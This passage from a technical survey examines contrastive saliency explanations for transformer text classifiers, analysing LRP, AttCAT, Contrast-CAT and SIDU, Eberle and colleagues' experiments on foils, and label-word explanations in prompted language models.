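so the subtraction restores the signed map. It works because Grad-SAM only adds up its layers. Rollout multiplies them, and two products of clipped matrices don't subtract to the unclipped product.

### Relevance that does not add up

LRP and gradient times input are attractive partly because their word scores should add up to the label's score, or to the difference between two labels' scores. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved that gradient times input loses this property in two parts of a transformer.

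One is layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in the network within a stable range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}.$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Doubling all the inputs leaves the outputs almost unchanged. Gradient times input, summed over the inputs, measures the response to exactly this kind of scaling, so the total is close to zero. Ali and colleagues give the exact relation between the total relevance $R$ before and after the layer:

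$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total gets through. Individual words can still have large values, but the positive and negative values must nearly cancel, no matter how far ahead the fact was.

Attention also stops gradient-times-input scores from adding up to the output, but for a different reason. Each token enters the calculation twice, once as content and once in the weights that set how much content to pass on. The function $f(x) = x \cdot x$ likewise uses its input twice. At $x = 3$, its output is 9 and its gradient is 6, so gradient times input gives 18. In an attention head, the size of the error depends on how the token vectors vary together with the matching scores used to compute the attention weights.

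Ali and colleagues repair both parts by treating the denominator in layer normalisation and the weights in attention as constants when they calculate the explanation. In the miniature example, fixing one of the two factors at 3 leaves a gradient of 3, so gradient times input gives the correct 9. With fixed weights, attention is a linear layer, so LRP's usual proportional rule applies.

In practice, the user blocks the gradient at a few places in the model's code and then runs ordinary gradient times input. With this change, the word scores on SST-2 added up to nearly the output score. The remaining differences probably come from constants in the network that don't belong to any word.

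To test the rankings, Ali and colleagues replaced every word with a marker for unknown words, then restored the originals from most to least relevant. The table gives the average probability of the correct label during the restoration for SST-2 and for IMDB, a larger collection of film reviews. A higher number means that the top-ranked words were enough to recover the correct label.

| Ranking | SST-2 | IMDB |
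|---|---:|---:|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| With attention repaired | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| With layer normalisation repaired | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| With both repaired | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the repair to layer normalisation. On IMDB the attention repair alone made the ranking slightly worse.

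Ali and colleagues also used the repaired method contrastively, although they didn't present it that way. They wanted to know whether DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, judged film reviews partly by the names in them, so they explained the difference between its positive and negative outputs. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed reviews most strongly towards positive, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" pushed them towards negative.

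Fixing the attention weights means the map no longer accounts for why attention went where it did. A word such as "but" may matter mainly by redirecting attention to what follows it, and would then get too little credit. AttnLRP (2024) avoids fixing the weights and sends part of the relevance through them, then through the softmax that produced them. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) passes relevance only through the attention heads it identifies as important and rescales the result to preserve the total. Preserving the total does not guarantee that the relevance is divided correctly among the words, because the division depends on which heads count as important.

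### Deleted words, markers and pieces of words

The sixth obstacle is that a word has no blurred version. Researchers can test an image map by blurring part of the picture, and the choice of filler seems to matter little. When Eriksson and colleagues kept only the parts that favoured the top bird label and replaced the rest with blur, zeros or an average colour, the label's relative probability was 0.858, 0.850 and 0.857 respectively. For text, Qiang and colleagues delete words in one test and replace them with padding markers in another, while Ali and colleagues use the marker for unknown words.

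Deleting a word or replacing it with a filler can produce text unlike anything in the training data. Deleting "not" from "i do not like this movie" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, but deleting "like" leaves "i do not this movie". If the probability of "negative" then falls, the cause may be the missing word or the broken sentence. With only two labels, any probability lost by the chosen label (the fact) goes to the other (the foil), so the effect of a broken sentence can look like evidence about why the classifier chose one over the other. Repeating the test with several fillers, as Eriksson and colleagues did for images, would at least show which results depend on the filler.

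The seventh obstacle is that some tokens are not whole words. In a classifier that reads only the CLS vector, all the relevance starts at the CLS marker, and the skip connections pass some of it straight down to the marker's own embedding. In the rollout example, the marker kept half of the total. Its embedding is the same for every review, so this share resembles the default preference described earlier for empty texts. It is best to report it separately, because rescaling the word scores to make up the total would attribute this share to the words.

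Transformers also split many words into pieces. Suppose "unfunny" is split into "un" and "funny", and the explanation gives them values of −2.5 and 1.5 for "positive rather than negative". Adding the values gives −1.0, averaging them gives −0.5, and keeping the one with the larger absolute value gives −2.5. If the map is meant to add up to the score difference, only the sum preserves the total. Deletion tests that remove single tokens can cause a worse problem by reversing a word's meaning. A test of why a review is negative might delete "un" as the strongest evidence and leave "funny" behind, so a test should delete all the pieces of a word together.

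### AttCAT and the deletion metrics

AttCAT adapts Grad-CAM to BERT while avoiding several of these obstacles. For each token it multiplies the vector in every layer by that vector's gradient, weights the result by attention, and adds up the layers:

$$s_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \bar\alpha_i^{\,l}\left(\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial h_i^{\,l}} \cdot h_i^{\,l}\right).$$

Here $\bar\alpha_i^{\,l}$ is the attention weight of token $i$ in layer $l$, averaged over the heads. Including the early layers reduces the effect of mixing and keeps the zeros in the last layer from erasing the map. Qiang and colleagues leave out the clipping so that the sign shows whether a word supports the label. In their example, "not" gets 0.72 for the label "negative" and "like" gets −0.37. But the values don't divide up the label score, because each layer is a separate account of the same score and AttCAT adds twelve of them.

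AttCAT explains one label without comparing it with a foil. But because it is linear in $z_a$ and the attention weights are the same for every label, one can subtract the foil's map from the fact's map to contrast the two labels.

Qiang and colleagues tested AttCAT on SST-2, three other sets of reviews (Amazon, Yelp and IMDB), and tasks such as detecting paraphrases. They used two deletion metrics that have become common for text. If $x_n$ is one of $N$ texts and $\tilde x_n^k$ is the same text without its top $k$ per cent of words, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the fact's probability, and the log-odds metric is the average change in its logarithm:

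$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \big[p_a(x_n) - p_a(\tilde x_n^k)\big], \qquad \text{LOdds}(k) = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \log\frac{p_a(\tilde x_n^k)}{p_a(x_n)}.$$

Researchers repeat this for several values of $k$ and average the results. A good map should have a high AOPC and a low log-odds value. The name "log-odds" is misleading, because the formula compares the same label before and after the deletion, whereas actual log-odds would compare the fact with its alternatives.

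AttCAT had an AOPC of 0.371 on SST-2 and 0.528 on IMDB, compared with 0.354 and 0.421 for the best earlier method. That earlier method scored slightly higher on one of the two paraphrase and inference tasks. Without the attention weights, AttCAT's scores on SST-2 and IMDB fell to 0.352 and 0.406, which Qiang and colleagues take as evidence for including them. The later tests by Han and colleagues don't support this as clearly. In BERT, the attention weights added only 0.009 on SST-2 and 0.012 on IMDB, and in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, they slightly lowered the score on all four sets of reviews.

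### Contrast-CAT

Han and colleagues start from a case in which AttCAT fails. BERT labels "It is very slow." negative, but AttCAT does not pick out "slow". They suspect that the token vectors contain features unrelated to the label, and they try to remove these by subtracting the vectors of another text:

$$s_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \bar\alpha_i^{\,l}\;\frac{\partial f_a}{\partial h_i^{\,l}} \cdot \big(h_i^{\,l} - r_i^{\,l}\big).$$

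The vectors $r_i^{l}$ come from a reference text in the training data for which the fact's output $f_a$ is below 0.001. One reference for "It is very slow." is "It is a whole lot of fun". The method subtracts the vectors position by position, so it compares "slow" with "whole".

The method stores 30 references for each label, which give 30 maps of every review. For each map, it deletes the top-ranked words from the review one by one and records the average fall in the probability of the fact (the label the classifier chose). It keeps only the maps whose fall is at least one standard deviation above the mean, and averages them to produce the final map.

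On BERT, Contrast-CAT had the highest AOPC on all four sets of reviews. On SST-2, for example, it scored 0.654, against 0.463 for TIS, a method that masks groups of words. It also came first on AG News, which has four topics, with 0.434 against 0.354. Han and colleagues found similar advantages with GPT-2 and Llama-2. Their log-odds results are hard to interpret because the formula gives negative numbers whenever the fact's probability falls, yet the printed values are all positive, so the values can't be compared with those for AttCAT.

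Contrast-CAT compares the input with a reference input that has a low probability for the fact, so despite its name, it does not explain why the classifier chose the fact over a named foil. When the only labels are positive and negative, every reference for "positive" is a text that BERT confidently calls negative, so the reference partly stands in for the foil. With four topics, the references for "sport" could come from any of the other three. The method also uses the gradient of the fact's output alone, so if that output is the raw score, a word like "film" in the toy review can still count as a reason for "positive". A contrastive version would need the gradient of $z_a - z_b$, and preferably references that the classifier labels as the foil.

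Han and colleagues tested whether the label of the reference matters. Averaged over the four sets of reviews, AOPC was 0.696 with their references, 0.519 with random ones and 0.129 with references that had the same label as the review. This is good evidence that the label matters, since same-label references did far worse than even raw attention. The gap between 0.696 and 0.519 is harder to interpret, because it is unclear from the description whether the maps with random references also went through the selection. If they didn't, the fair comparison is between 0.519 and 0.556, the score of Contrast-CAT before selection.

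The selection is a bigger problem, because Contrast-CAT picks its maps with a deletion test and Han and colleagues then judge them by deletion. In their results, Contrast-CAT leads TIS (which averages 0.534) by 0.022 without selection and by 0.162 with it. Stricter selection also raised the score steadily (on SST-2, from 0.493 to 0.577 to 0.654). Choosing maps this way is legitimate for finding the words whose removal most weakens the prediction of the fact. But the rival methods had one attempt per review and Contrast-CAT had thirty, so the comparison is weak evidence of the value of subtracting references.

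A rival method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients, without clipping, raises a further doubt. It scores near the bottom when the most relevant words are removed first. Han and colleagues also ran the test with the least relevant words removed first, where a good map should have a low AOPC. Reversing a method's ranking of the words swaps its scores on the two tests. The table gives averages over the four sets of reviews, calculated from their results.

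| Ranking | Most relevant first (higher is better) | Least relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contrast-CAT | 0.696 | 0.075 |
| TIS | 0.534 | 0.143 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.071 | 0.689 |
| Attention times gradient, reversed | 0.689 | 0.071 |

When reversed, this simple method does about as well as Contrast-CAT on both tests, without using references or selection. A wrong sign in the code would explain the result. Qiang and colleagues tested what seems to be the same method and found it average, which also suggests an error but doesn't prove one.

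The metrics also do not account for the foil. With two labels this matters little, because any probability the fact loses goes to the foil. With the four topics of AG News, a fall in "sport" from 0.9 to 0.3 gets the same score whether the lost probability goes to "business" or is spread over all three alternatives. The coverage and flip rate from the speech translation study would distinguish these cases.

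### SIDU for text

SIDU (similarity difference and uniqueness) also comes from image research. It masks parts of the input in several ways and gives more weight to masks that preserve the original prediction and whose predictions differ from those of other masks. Parola, Jahromi and colleagues adapted it to BERT and RoBERTa in *Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks*. An image network's feature maps can serve as masks, but a transformer has none, so they made masks by comparing each token's final vector with that of the CLS marker. To hide the tokens that a mask leaves out, they set either the embeddings of those tokens to zero or the attention to them to zero in every layer.

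If $P$ is the original prediction for the chosen label and $P_m$ is the prediction with mask $m$, the weight of the mask is

$$W_m = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert P - P_m\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\sum_{m'} \lVert P_m - P_{m'}\rVert,$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the first factor falls as the prediction changes. The heatmap is the weighted average of the highest-weighted masks.

Parola and colleagues tried two kinds of mask. One groups tokens whose vectors lie at similar angles to the marker's, using a technique from topology called persistent homology. The other starts with the single token most similar to the marker and adds the next most similar tokens until the mask includes them all. They compared the heatmaps with passages that people had marked as reasons for the label in 2,000 film reviews. For BERT, the average heat inside and outside those passages was:

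| Method | Inside | Outside |
|---|---:|---:|
| SIDU, topological masks | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| SIDU, similarity masks | 0.735 | 0.341 |
| SHAP | 0.583 | 0.030 |
| LIME | 0.312 | 0.011 |

The topological masks failed, and results on Canadian refugee decisions were similar. The similarity masks found much of what people had marked, but they also highlighted much other text. SHAP better separated the marked text from the rest, with a difference of 0.553 against 0.394 for the similarity masks. Parola and colleagues prefer the similarity masks because they highlight whole phrases, as people do. This is an argument about plausibility, and they did not test faithfulness.

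SIDU also scores one label at a time, without a foil, and the similarity masks make this hard to fix. Each mask contains all the tokens of the previous one, so a token appears in every mask that contains a token less similar to the marker, and its heat can never be lower than that token's. The label affects how quickly the heat falls from one token to the next, but the order depends only on similarity to the marker, which is the same for every label. Apart from ties, "Why positive?" and "Why negative?" therefore get the same ranking of words, as they do with raw attention.

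## How much the answers differ with two labels and with more

Most saliency methods, unlike SIDU's similarity masks, let the label affect the ranking of words. They can still produce nearly the same map whether or not the user names a foil. Eberle and colleagues measured how often this happens in text classifiers, and also asked people questions with and without a foil.

They used four collections of English texts. Two of them, SST-2 and DynaSent, are about sentiment. DynaSent has about 122,000 sentences labelled positive, neutral or negative. The third collection contains 10,000 short biographies of people in five medical occupations (psychologist, surgeon, nurse, dentist and physician). The fourth contains the opening summaries of 10,000 Wikipedia articles about animals from eight groups, such as birds and spiders.

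Eberle and colleagues used nine models, the small, base and large versions of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had an ordinary output layer with one score per label. T5 writes the label as a word, so its label score is the score of that word. With each of three saliency methods (gradient times input, gradient norms and LRP), they made one map for the fact's score alone and one for the score difference.

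### Two sentiment labels

For sentiment they used only the base version of RoBERTa, with LRP, on sentences in which people had already marked the important words. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, had collected those marks by asking six people per sentence to choose a label and highlight the evidence for it. Eberle and colleagues turned each saliency map into a highlight of the same kind by keeping as many top-ranked words as people had marked. They then compared the highlights using Cohen's kappa,

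$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E},$$

where $A$ is the share of words on which two highlights agree and $E$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Identical highlights have a kappa of 1, and unrelated ones have a kappa of about 0.

On SST-2, the maps with and without a foil agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99. The numbers behind the maps correlated above 0.99 before they were converted to highlights, so the match does not come from the conversion. The results on DynaSent were almost the same. The maps agreed much less with people, with a kappa of 0.46 on SST-2 and 0.41 on DynaSent.

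The DynaSent result is harder to interpret because it is unclear how many labels the model had. Eberle and colleagues call the task binary, and every sentence they explain is positive or negative. But the sentences come from Jakobsen and colleagues, who left out neutral sentences only when people marked the evidence for each label, because they thought marking evidence for neutrality made little sense. The DynaSent models that Jakobsen and colleagues trained had all three labels. If Eberle and colleagues trained their model the same way, it also computed a neutral score. SST-2 has no neutral label, so its result is safer evidence about the two-label case.

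### Why two scores become mirror images

Eberle and colleagues tentatively suggest that with two labels, LRP already compares the fact with its only alternative. But LRP computes the positive label's map from the positive score alone, without using the negative label's weights. If that map already contains the comparison, training must have put it into the positive score. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, shows how this could happen.

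As noted earlier, the gradients of the training loss for the label vectors add up to zero. With two labels they are therefore equal and opposite, and plain gradient steps leave the sum $w_{\text{pos}} + w_{\text{neg}}$ at its starting value, here called $s_0$. Any score is half the difference between the two scores plus or minus half their sum, so for a linear saliency method $S$,

$$S(z_{\text{pos}}) = \tfrac12\, S(z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}}) + \tfrac12\, S(s_0\cdot h).$$

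The constants $b_k$ drop out because they do not depend on any word. If the last term is small, the single-label map is about half the contrastive map and ranks the words in the same order.

The last term should be small in most cases. Software usually starts the label vectors at small random numbers, and training gives the rest of the network no reason to make their sum matter. For a text whose correct label is "positive", the loss affects the pooled vector $h$ through

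$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h} = -p_{\text{neg}}\,(w_{\text{pos}} - w_{\text{neg}}),$$

which pushes $h$ along the difference between the label vectors. The sum of two long random vectors is nearly perpendicular to their difference, so the score difference can grow a lot while $s_0 \cdot h$ hardly changes.

The steps still cancel with AdamW, which Eberle and colleagues used to train RoBERTa. AdamW divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's size, and since the two gradients differ only in sign, it divides both by the same amount. AdamW can also shrink all the weights a little at every step, which would make the sum even smaller.

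The toy classifier from the earlier sections does not behave like this, because its contributions are invented. Splitting its positive column into the two parts shows what training would remove:

| Word | Half the sum of both scores | Half the difference | Positive score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| film | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| gorgeous | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| but | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| slow | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

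A classifier trained on two labels from small starting weights would have values near zero in the first column of numbers. "Film" would then disappear from the single-label map, and "slow" would count against "positive" two thirds as strongly as "gorgeous" counts for it, as in the contrastive map.

The reported correlation also indicates roughly how small the common part must have been. If the maps of the sum and the difference are unrelated, a correlation above 0.99 requires the values in the sum's map to vary less than one seventh as much as those in the difference's map. Eberle and colleagues don't report the sums of the scores, which would test the derivation directly. Anyone with a two-label classifier can run this test by adding its two scores for each of a few hundred texts. If the sums vary far less than the differences, a map of one score will probably answer both questions.

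### Three labels or more

With three labels, the gradients of the label vectors still add up to zero, but the two wrong labels share the downward push in proportion to their probabilities. No label is the mirror image of another. Suppose the three scores add up to zero for every text. With $a$ for the fact, $b$ for the foil and $c$ for the third label,

$$z_a - z_b = \tfrac32\, z_a + \tfrac12\,(z_c - z_b).$$

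The first term on the right is the single-label map, scaled up. The second compares the two labels that the classifier rejected. A word that favours $c$ over $b$ therefore contributes to the contrastive map even if it has no effect on the fact's score. AdamW adds a further discrepancy, because its steps no longer cancel exactly when the three gradients differ in size.

How far the two maps differ depends on how the fact's map relates to the foil's. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between those two maps across the words of a text, and let $r$ be how much the fact's values vary relative to the foil's. The correlation between the single-label map and the contrastive map is then

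$$\operatorname{corr}\big(S(z_a),\, S(z_a) - S(z_b)\big) = \frac{r-\rho}{\sqrt{r^2 - 2\rho r + 1}} .$$

If two maps are perfect mirror images, then $\rho = -1$ and the correlation is 1 for any $r$. If $C$ labels have maps that are equally strong, equally related to each other and add up to zero, then $\rho = -1/(C-1)$. The table shows the results for this case and some others.

| Case | $\rho$ | $r$ | Correlation |
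|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two mirror-image labels | −1.00 | any | 1.00 |
| Three balanced labels | −0.50 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Five balanced labels | −0.25 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Five labels, fact's map twice as strong | −0.25 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Five labels, fact's map three times as strong | −0.25 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Fact and foil rely on mostly the same words | 0.70 | 1 | 0.39 |

Eberle and colleagues measured these correlations on the full test sets of biographies and animal articles. They used Spearman correlations, which compare only how the words rank, so their figures may not match the formula exactly.

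| Model | Biographies: small, base, large | Animals: small, base, large |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.90, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76, 0.74, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38, 0.48, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.79, 0.54 |

The number of labels does not explain this pattern, because RoBERTa's maps agree better on eight groups of animals than on five occupations. Accuracy does not explain the differences between models either. All nine classified between 87 and 90 per cent of the biographies correctly, but their correlations range from 0.38 to 0.93.

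Two maps can have a correlation that looks high and yet differ in ways that matter to the reader. In the toy review, the positive map has a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the map for "positive rather than negative", about the same as GPT-2's values. Yet the word "but" supports "positive" in one map and counts against it in the other, and "film" ranks second in the positive map but is irrelevant in the other. When the foil is "neutral", the correlation is exactly 1.00, because the words stay in the same order.

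The foil made less difference when the classifier was certain. Eberle and colleagues found that the gap between the top two labels' probabilities correlated with the similarity of the two maps, at 0.6 to 0.73 for RoBERTa with LRP. The formula suggests that this is because a confident classifier tends to have strong evidence for the fact and little for the foil, so $r$ is large and subtracting the foil's map changes little. If the foil scores badly because the words that support the fact count against it, $\rho$ is negative and the maps also become more alike. A test set full of easy texts will therefore make the foil seem less important than it is in close decisions, where people are more likely to ask "Why not the other label?". Eriksson and colleagues saw a similar effect in pictures with one dominant label.

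### Why T5 differs

The mirror-image argument fails for a model that writes its label as a word, even when only two words are acceptable answers. T5 computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax to all of them. When training raises the score of "nurse", it lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so "surgeon" receives only part of the decrease. Training also reinforces anything that raises the scores of all five occupation words together, because this makes the model write an occupation rather than an unrelated word. Words in the biography that have this effect raise the scores of both the fact and the foil.

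The vectors for "nurse" and "surgeon" also start from values learned in earlier training on ordinary text, where the two words appear in similar contexts, rather than from small random numbers. Both effects should make $\rho$ positive, and the last row of the table shows that a positive $\rho$ could produce correlations as low as those of the small T5.

This part of the derivation has less support than the part about two labels. Eberle and colleagues did not run T5 on sentiment, and T5 differs from the other models in more than its output. GPT-2 had an ordinary output layer with one score per label, but its maps changed much more than RoBERTa's when a foil was added, so something other than label words must also affect the result. Still, T5 was also the exception when Eberle and colleagues measured how evenly a map's values were spread over the words. For the other models, this depended more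 on the saliency method than on whether there was a foil. They connect T5's behaviour with Yin and Neubig's finding that contrastive explanations of a language model's next word have benefits.

### What people marked

Eberle and colleagues also tested whether people's own explanations look more like contrastive maps. For 100 of the biographies, they asked people to mark the words that answer either "Why is the person in the following short bio described as a surgeon?" or "…a surgeon rather than a dentist?", changing the occupations to suit the text. Three people marked each biography for each question.

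People marked about eight words for the plain question and four for the contrastive one. In the biography of a surgeon who had trained in facial reconstruction and in head and neck surgery, they marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" only for the plain question. When a text had one obvious clue, the foil made no difference. In a dentist's short biography from the published data, coastalcph's *medical bios*, people marked "Dental Clinic" both with "nurse" as the foil and with no foil.

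Part of the drop from eight words to four may come from the instructions and the screening of annotators. Both groups had to mark all the relevant words, but the contrastive group also had to mark only words that supported the given occupation and not the foil. That group had first passed a trial round, in which Eberle and colleagues checked whether people followed the guidelines and excluded those who agreed too little with the others. People who had been told to be precise and selected for it would probably mark fewer words even without a foil.

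Highlights made for different questions differed in length, but two of them agreed about as well as two made for the same question. Between the questions, kappa ranged from 0.4 for "physician" to 0.73 for "dentist". Agreement within each question was also lowest for "physician" and highest for "dentist". All the biographies of dentists contained specialised words such as "dental", but only half of those of physicians contained even "medical" or "medicine".

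Kappa is lower when one person marks more words than another, so these figures understate how similar the choices were. Suppose one person marks eight words of a 60-word biography, and another marks four of those eight. They agree on 56 of the 60 words, but kappa is only 0.63. So values between 0.4 and 0.73 are consistent with people mostly choosing a subset of the same words when someone names a foil.

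Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively, but their results don't settle this. People would also answer the two questions similarly if they always had a foil in mind, and Miller holds that a plain "Why P?" usually has an unstated foil. The guidelines for both questions listed the five possible occupations (psychologist, surgeon, nurse, dentist and physician), so even people asked the plain question may have been looking for words that separate these occupations. A plain question with no list of alternatives would have been a better comparison.

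Adding a foil did not bring the models' maps closer to people's highlights either. For the base versions of the three models, the two kinds of map agreed with the two kinds of human highlight to a similar degree, with differences of at most 0.06 in most cases. However, the comparison counted only the top-ranked words, so it missed words that strongly favour the foil, which rank at the bottom of a contrastive map. In the toy review, a one-word highlight would be "gorgeous" for both questions and would not show that "slow" counts much more heavily against "positive" when "negative" is the foil.

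People also left out some of the words the models used. Nobody marked a gendered word as evidence for an occupation, but such words were among the five most important in many of the models' explanations, especially for GPT-2. In the biographies, 91 per cent of the nurses were women and 85 per cent of the surgeons were men. An explanation that reveals this bias would rightly score badly for plausibility, so agreement with people can't show which kind of map is more faithful.

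How well explanations agree with people's marks can also depend on who the annotators are. Jakobsen and colleagues balanced their annotators by age and ethnicity and found that models' explanations tended to agree best with the marks of older or white annotators. Eberle and colleagues took a majority vote, which hides such differences. They did not show the finished maps to anyone, and they note that a further study would be needed to find out whether the maps help people understand a model.

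### Newer models and finer labels

All nine models are old and small by 2026 standards, since the three families date from 2019 and 2020 and the largest model has 750 million parameters. More recent papers often use a score difference without measuring what the foil adds. For example, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark of about 29,000 samples in which a model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb. It always explains the score of the chosen form minus that of the other. In their 2025 tests on text classifiers, Han and colleagues varied the reference text but not the foil.

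Tan and colleagues came closer to the question in 2026, using Qwen3 language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They took 12 cases in which a model wrote a wrong token and tried three more foils in each. On average, 7.51 of the ten prompt tokens that most favoured the wrong token were also in the top ten with another foil. Tan and colleagues take this to suggest that the choice among plausible foils matters little for their conclusions.

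The overlap could mean that most of each map came from the wrong token's own score, which is the same in every comparison. It could also mean that the foils were nearly equivalent, as different ways of correcting the same mistake often are. A single-label map of the same cases would have helped decide between these explanations. The count also covers only tokens that favoured the fact, while a new foil might mainly change which tokens count against the fact.

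The evidence also lacks tests on large sets of similar labels. Eberle and colleagues say that the occupations they used as labels may be too different to need a contrast (a dentist and a psychologist have little in common), and that hundreds of closely related labels could give different results. In *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets*, Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues (2024) argue that contrastive explanations suit similar labels better than ordinary word scores do. They designed a tool for such classifiers with six specialists, but their evidence comes from case studies and the specialists' feedback, not from a comparison of saliency maps.

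They also point out that an earlier tool, which lets users compare two labels at a time, becomes impractical when there are many labels, because a classifier with 100 labels has 4,950 pairs. They argue that a list of distinguishing words may not make clear how each word relates to either label, so their tool also shows related words and concepts.

The formula above supports their view that similar labels need a contrastive explanation, at least for close decisions. In a set of 200 occupations, every medical word in a biography would raise the scores for both "surgeon" and "physician", so their maps would be similar. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, the correlation between the single-label and contrastive maps would be only 0.32. In the set of five medical occupations, a word like "medical" does little to distinguish one occupation from another, so the classifier is less likely to add it to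 several scores at once. A test on five occupations may therefore miss the case where naming the foil would change the answer most.

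## Language models that write the label as a word

Many people now classify reviews without training a classifier. They give a language model an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?", add the review, and read the next word the model writes, such as "positive", as the label word. As with T5, the fact and the foil are two entries in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and the difference between their scores can be used as before. But a single-label map has to account for much more than the choice between two labels, which may partly explain T5's low correlations in the previous section.

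### What the instruction contributes

Suppose the instruction adds 12.0 to the scores of both "positive" and "negative", while the review adds 6.0 to "positive" and 3.5 to "negative". The scores are then 18.0 and 15.5. A map of the "positive" score gives two thirds of the credit to the instruction, although the instruction favours neither label. The difference between the scores is 2.5, which gives odds of about 12 to 1 for "positive", and all of it comes from the review.

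"Why positive?" now covers two questions: why the model wrote a label word at all, and why it wrote this one. With $a$ for the fact and $b$ for the foil, the logarithm of the fact's probability splits into the same two parts:

$$\log p_a = \log(p_a + p_b) + \log\frac{p_a}{p_a+p_b}.$$

The first part depends on how the two label words compare with the rest of the vocabulary, and the second depends only on the difference between their scores. For example, suppose that for every prompt, all the other tokens together have the same probability as one token with a score of 17.0.

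| Prompt | Probability of "positive" | Probability of "negative" | Share of "positive" between the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction and review | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Review alone | 0.00002 | 0.000001 | 0.92 |
| Instruction alone | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

Deleting the instruction makes "positive" almost impossible, so a deletion test that measures only that word's probability would give the instruction a high importance score. However, the probability of "positive" relative to the other label stays exactly the same. Deleting the review makes the two labels equally likely.

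Explaining the probability of "positive" instead of its score does not help much here. It compares "positive" with all the other tokens, weighted by their probability, and "negative" has only 18 per cent of the probability that "positive" leaves over. The other 82 per cent belongs to tokens that nobody would consider as labels.

Real instructions can favor one label. If the instruction in this example added 12.0 to "positive" but 11.2 to "negative", the lead would be 3.3, and 0.8 of it would come from the instruction. A contrastive map would show this bias, but a single-label map would show the same 12.0 as before. Prompts that include worked examples can be more biased, for instance if most of the examples are positive.

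### Pieces, synonyms and unlisted labels

A label word may consist of several tokens. If the labels are "very positive" and "very negative", comparing their first tokens compares "very" with itself. The comparison should start at the first position where the labels differ, here called $m$, with the shared tokens treated as already written. For the complete labels,

$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \big(z_{a_m} - z_{b_m}\big) + \sum_{i>m}\log p(a_i) - \sum_{i>m}\log p(b_i),$$

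where each probability is conditional on the prompt and on the earlier tokens of the same label. The first term is an ordinary score difference. The later terms need probabilities because the two labels now follow different texts, so their softmax sums no longer cancel. If the first distinctive token almost guarantees the rest of the label, the later terms are close to zero and one can ignore them. That fails when one label is the beginning of another word, as with "studente" and "studentessa" in the speech translation study.

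Synonyms are a different problem. A model that considers a review bad may spread its probability over "negative", "Negative" and "bad", so that "negative" alone looks like a weaker rival than it is. One can treat a set of words $B$ as a single label with the score

$$Z_B = \log\sum_{w\in B} e^{z_w}.$$

The difference between two such scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the sets' total probabilities, and any amount added equally to every token's score still cancels. If "bad" had a score of 15.0 in the example, it would raise the foil's combined score from 15.5 to about 15.97 and reduce the lead from 2.5 to about 2.03.

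Using a synonym alone as the foil is riskier, because the instruction may list only one of the two words. The next table adds invented contributions for three words not listed in the instruction, this time with a lower score for "bad".

| Foil for "positive" | From the instruction | From the review | Score difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| negative | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| bad | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
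| neutral | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| mixed | 5.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |

Most of the lead over "bad" comes from vocabulary, because the prompt asked for "negative". In the last row, "The film is gorgeous but slow", a reader may well have expected "mixed", and the review text favours "mixed" by 1.0. The model chose "positive" instead because the instruction did not offer "mixed". Someone who wants to know how the model interpreted the review should add "mixed" to the instruction and run it again.

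"Neutral" and "mixed" are different foils, although many datasets merge them. Explaining why a model didn't answer "neutral" means looking for signs of a strong opinion, while explaining why it didn't answer "mixed" means looking for signs that the opinion is one-sided. A trained two-label classifier can't give either answer, but a prompted model can, even when the prompt doesn't list them.

### The tests by Yin and Neubig

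Yin and Neubig developed their contrastive formulas for language models in general, where the two questions are easy to tell apart. In their example from earlier, "Can you stop the dog from barking", the single-label map gave the most weight to "from", the last word before the prediction. That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next, but not why the verb is "barking". Only the maps with a foil highlighted "dog" and "stop".

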